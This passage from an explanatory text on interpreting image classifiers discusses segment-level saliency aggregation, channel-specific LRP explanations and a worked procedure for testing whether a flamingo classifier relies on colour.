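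The method that corrected shortcuts most consistently in their study uses a generative model to change each photograph just enough to change the prediction. If the watermark gets bolder while the mouth stays the same, the altered image shows both what the classifier responds to and where it is. A judge picks out such misleading changes, and the altered images go back into the training data with their original labels. This method gave the highest average accuracy across groups in six of the nine versions. In one version of the smile data, it raised that accuracy from 51% to 80%. The judge was a network trained on balanced data, so a person who doesn't know the task as well might do worse.

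Another weakness of grouping maps by shape is that the same watermark produces a different pattern when it is in a different corner. *Aggregating Local Saliency Maps for Semi-Global Explainable Image Classification* (Hinns and Martens, 2025) instead groups attribution values by named segment, such as eyes, mane or watermark. A second model finds these segments in each picture. The method averages the attribution in each segment, takes the absolute value of that average, ranks the segments by it, and then averages each segment's rank over many pictures.

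To test this, they trained networks to tell horses from zebras and put a watermark in a random corner of some of the zebra pictures. They then made LRP maps of test pictures that all had the watermark. The table shows the watermark's average rank among 12 segments, where 1 is the most important.

| Zebra training pictures with watermark | Average rank of watermark |
| --- | --- |
| 0% | 9.5 |
| 10% | 9.7 |
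| 15% | 5.0 |
| 20% | 3.9 |
| 25% | 2.3 |
| 50% | 1.9 |

The watermark stands out once it appears on 15% of the zebra training pictures. Accuracy reveals its effect only at a much higher percentage. At 25%, adding the watermark to the test pictures changed accuracy by only 3.6 points, compared with 50 points when every zebra training picture had one. But accuracy is a coarse measure because it ignores changes in the score that leave the label the same. Measuring the change in the zebra logit might have revealed the effect at an equally low percentage.

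The low rank at 0% is encouraging, because the maps in the previous section highlighted the watermark even for networks trained without one. Hinns and Martens average the values within each segment before dropping the sign, so positive and negative values cancel out, which may explain some of the difference. But they did not train a network on pictures in which horses and zebras had the watermark equally often, so their test doesn't show whether the ranking distinguishes a shortcut from a feature the network has learned to discount.

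A second test compared two networks trained to recognise actions such as climbing, diving and fishing. One was trained on images that showed each action almost entirely in its typical setting, and the other on a more varied set. The person ranked higher in the second network for all three actions, as we would hope. A comparison like this is easier to interpret than one network's ranking because both networks are tested with the same segments and attribution method.

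The main limitation is that someone has to name the segments. Hinns and Martens listed "watermark" because they had added the watermarks themselves. A segment's name also doesn't show which of its properties the network uses, so a high rank for "eyes" could reflect their shape, colour or just their contrast with the fur.

### Naming the internal feature

In *Revealing Hidden Context Bias in Segmentation and Object Detection through Concept-specific Explanations*, Dreyer, Achtibat and colleagues look inside the network to find out what it uses. They start with LRP but pass the relevance back through one feature map, or channel, of a chosen layer at a time, which gives a separate heatmap for each channel. To see what a channel responds to, they collect the pictures in which it received the most relevance and crop them to the parts responsible.

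Suppose that, for the flamingo, a channel that responds to pink receives 6 of the 8 points and one that responds to curved necks receives 2. An ordinary map adds the two together over the bird, whereas a separate map for each channel shows where its own points fall. The example pictures suggest what each channel stands for.

Dreyer and colleagues applied the method to networks that outline objects or draw boxes around them. In a photograph of a horse at a hurdle, one channel that contributed to the horse's outline had its relevance on the hurdle. The channel's example pictures showed vertical bars, so the network was apparently using the hurdle as a clue. An ordinary heatmap could have shown that the hurdle mattered, but not that the network was responding to its bars.

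Switching off channels one at a time lowered the output faster when starting with the most relevant channels than with the most active ones. This makes sense because a channel can be active because of the rider without contributing to "horse". The result is good evidence that the relevance scores reflect what the network computes, at least at the level of channels.

The names are less certain because people choose them by looking at example pictures, and pictures of vertical bars may also share a colour or a type of background. Dreyer and colleagues treat each channel as a separate concept, but a network can spread one concept over many channels or use one channel for several. A name is best treated as a hypothesis to test with new pictures.

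### A procedure for reading a map

Training a network until its maps look right may not remove a shortcut that the maps revealed. One programmer tried this on a small problem with handwritten digits, as a step towards making a classifier place its relevance on the animal instead of the snow. The network learned to satisfy the relevance measure without learning what the programmer wanted. Penalising the coloured patches in the skin-lesion experiment worked better, but it did not remove the shortcut either. A sensible map is therefore weak evidence of what a network has learned, especially if training rewarded such maps.

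The following steps make a map more informative. Suppose, for example, that we want to know whether a classifier recognises flamingos by their colour, and its map for one photograph highlights the bird and some of the lagoon.

1. **Fix the class, output and baseline.** We choose the "flamingo" logit. Subtracting the logit for "spoonbill" could hide the effect of colour, because some spoonbills are pink too. A blurred baseline would also be a poor choice, since it would keep most of the pink. We use plain grey.
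2. **Keep the object and vary the context.** We paste the same bird onto several other lagoons and onto several roads and lawns, then record the logit and make a new map each time. The other lagoons show how much of any change comes from the pasting. If the logit is 9.0 on lagoons and 8.2 on the other backgrounds, the lagoon helps, but only a little.
3. **Include images of other classes.** We make "flamingo" maps for photographs of grey herons and pink flowers. Negative values on the heron's feathers would suggest that the wrong colour counts against "flamingo", which maps of flamingos alone could miss. This is the non-target attribution described earlier.
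4. **Compare with other models.** We make the same maps for an untrained network and for one trained on black-and-white copies of the photographs. If these maps cover the bird as well, the original map tells us nothing about colour. Training each network several times shows how much the maps vary by chance.
5. **Confirm by intervention.** We change the bird's colour and shape separately and measure the logit, along with a control change that should have little effect.

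Suppose the last step gives these results for the original photograph.

| Change to the bird | "Flamingo" logit |
| --- | --- |
| None | 9.1 |
| Slightly different pink | 8.9 |
| White | 3.4 |
| Pieces shuffled, colours kept | 7.8 |

The control lowers the logit by only 0.2, so the process of editing the colour has little effect by itself. Turning the bird white lowers the logit by 5.7, compared with 1.3 for breaking up its shape. In this photograph, the classifier depends much more on colour than on shape. We would need to test many photographs before saying the same of flamingos in general, and other edits might give somewhat different numbers. Young flamingos are grey, so photographs of them offer a further check that needs no editing. If the classifier relies on pink, it should often fail to recognise them.
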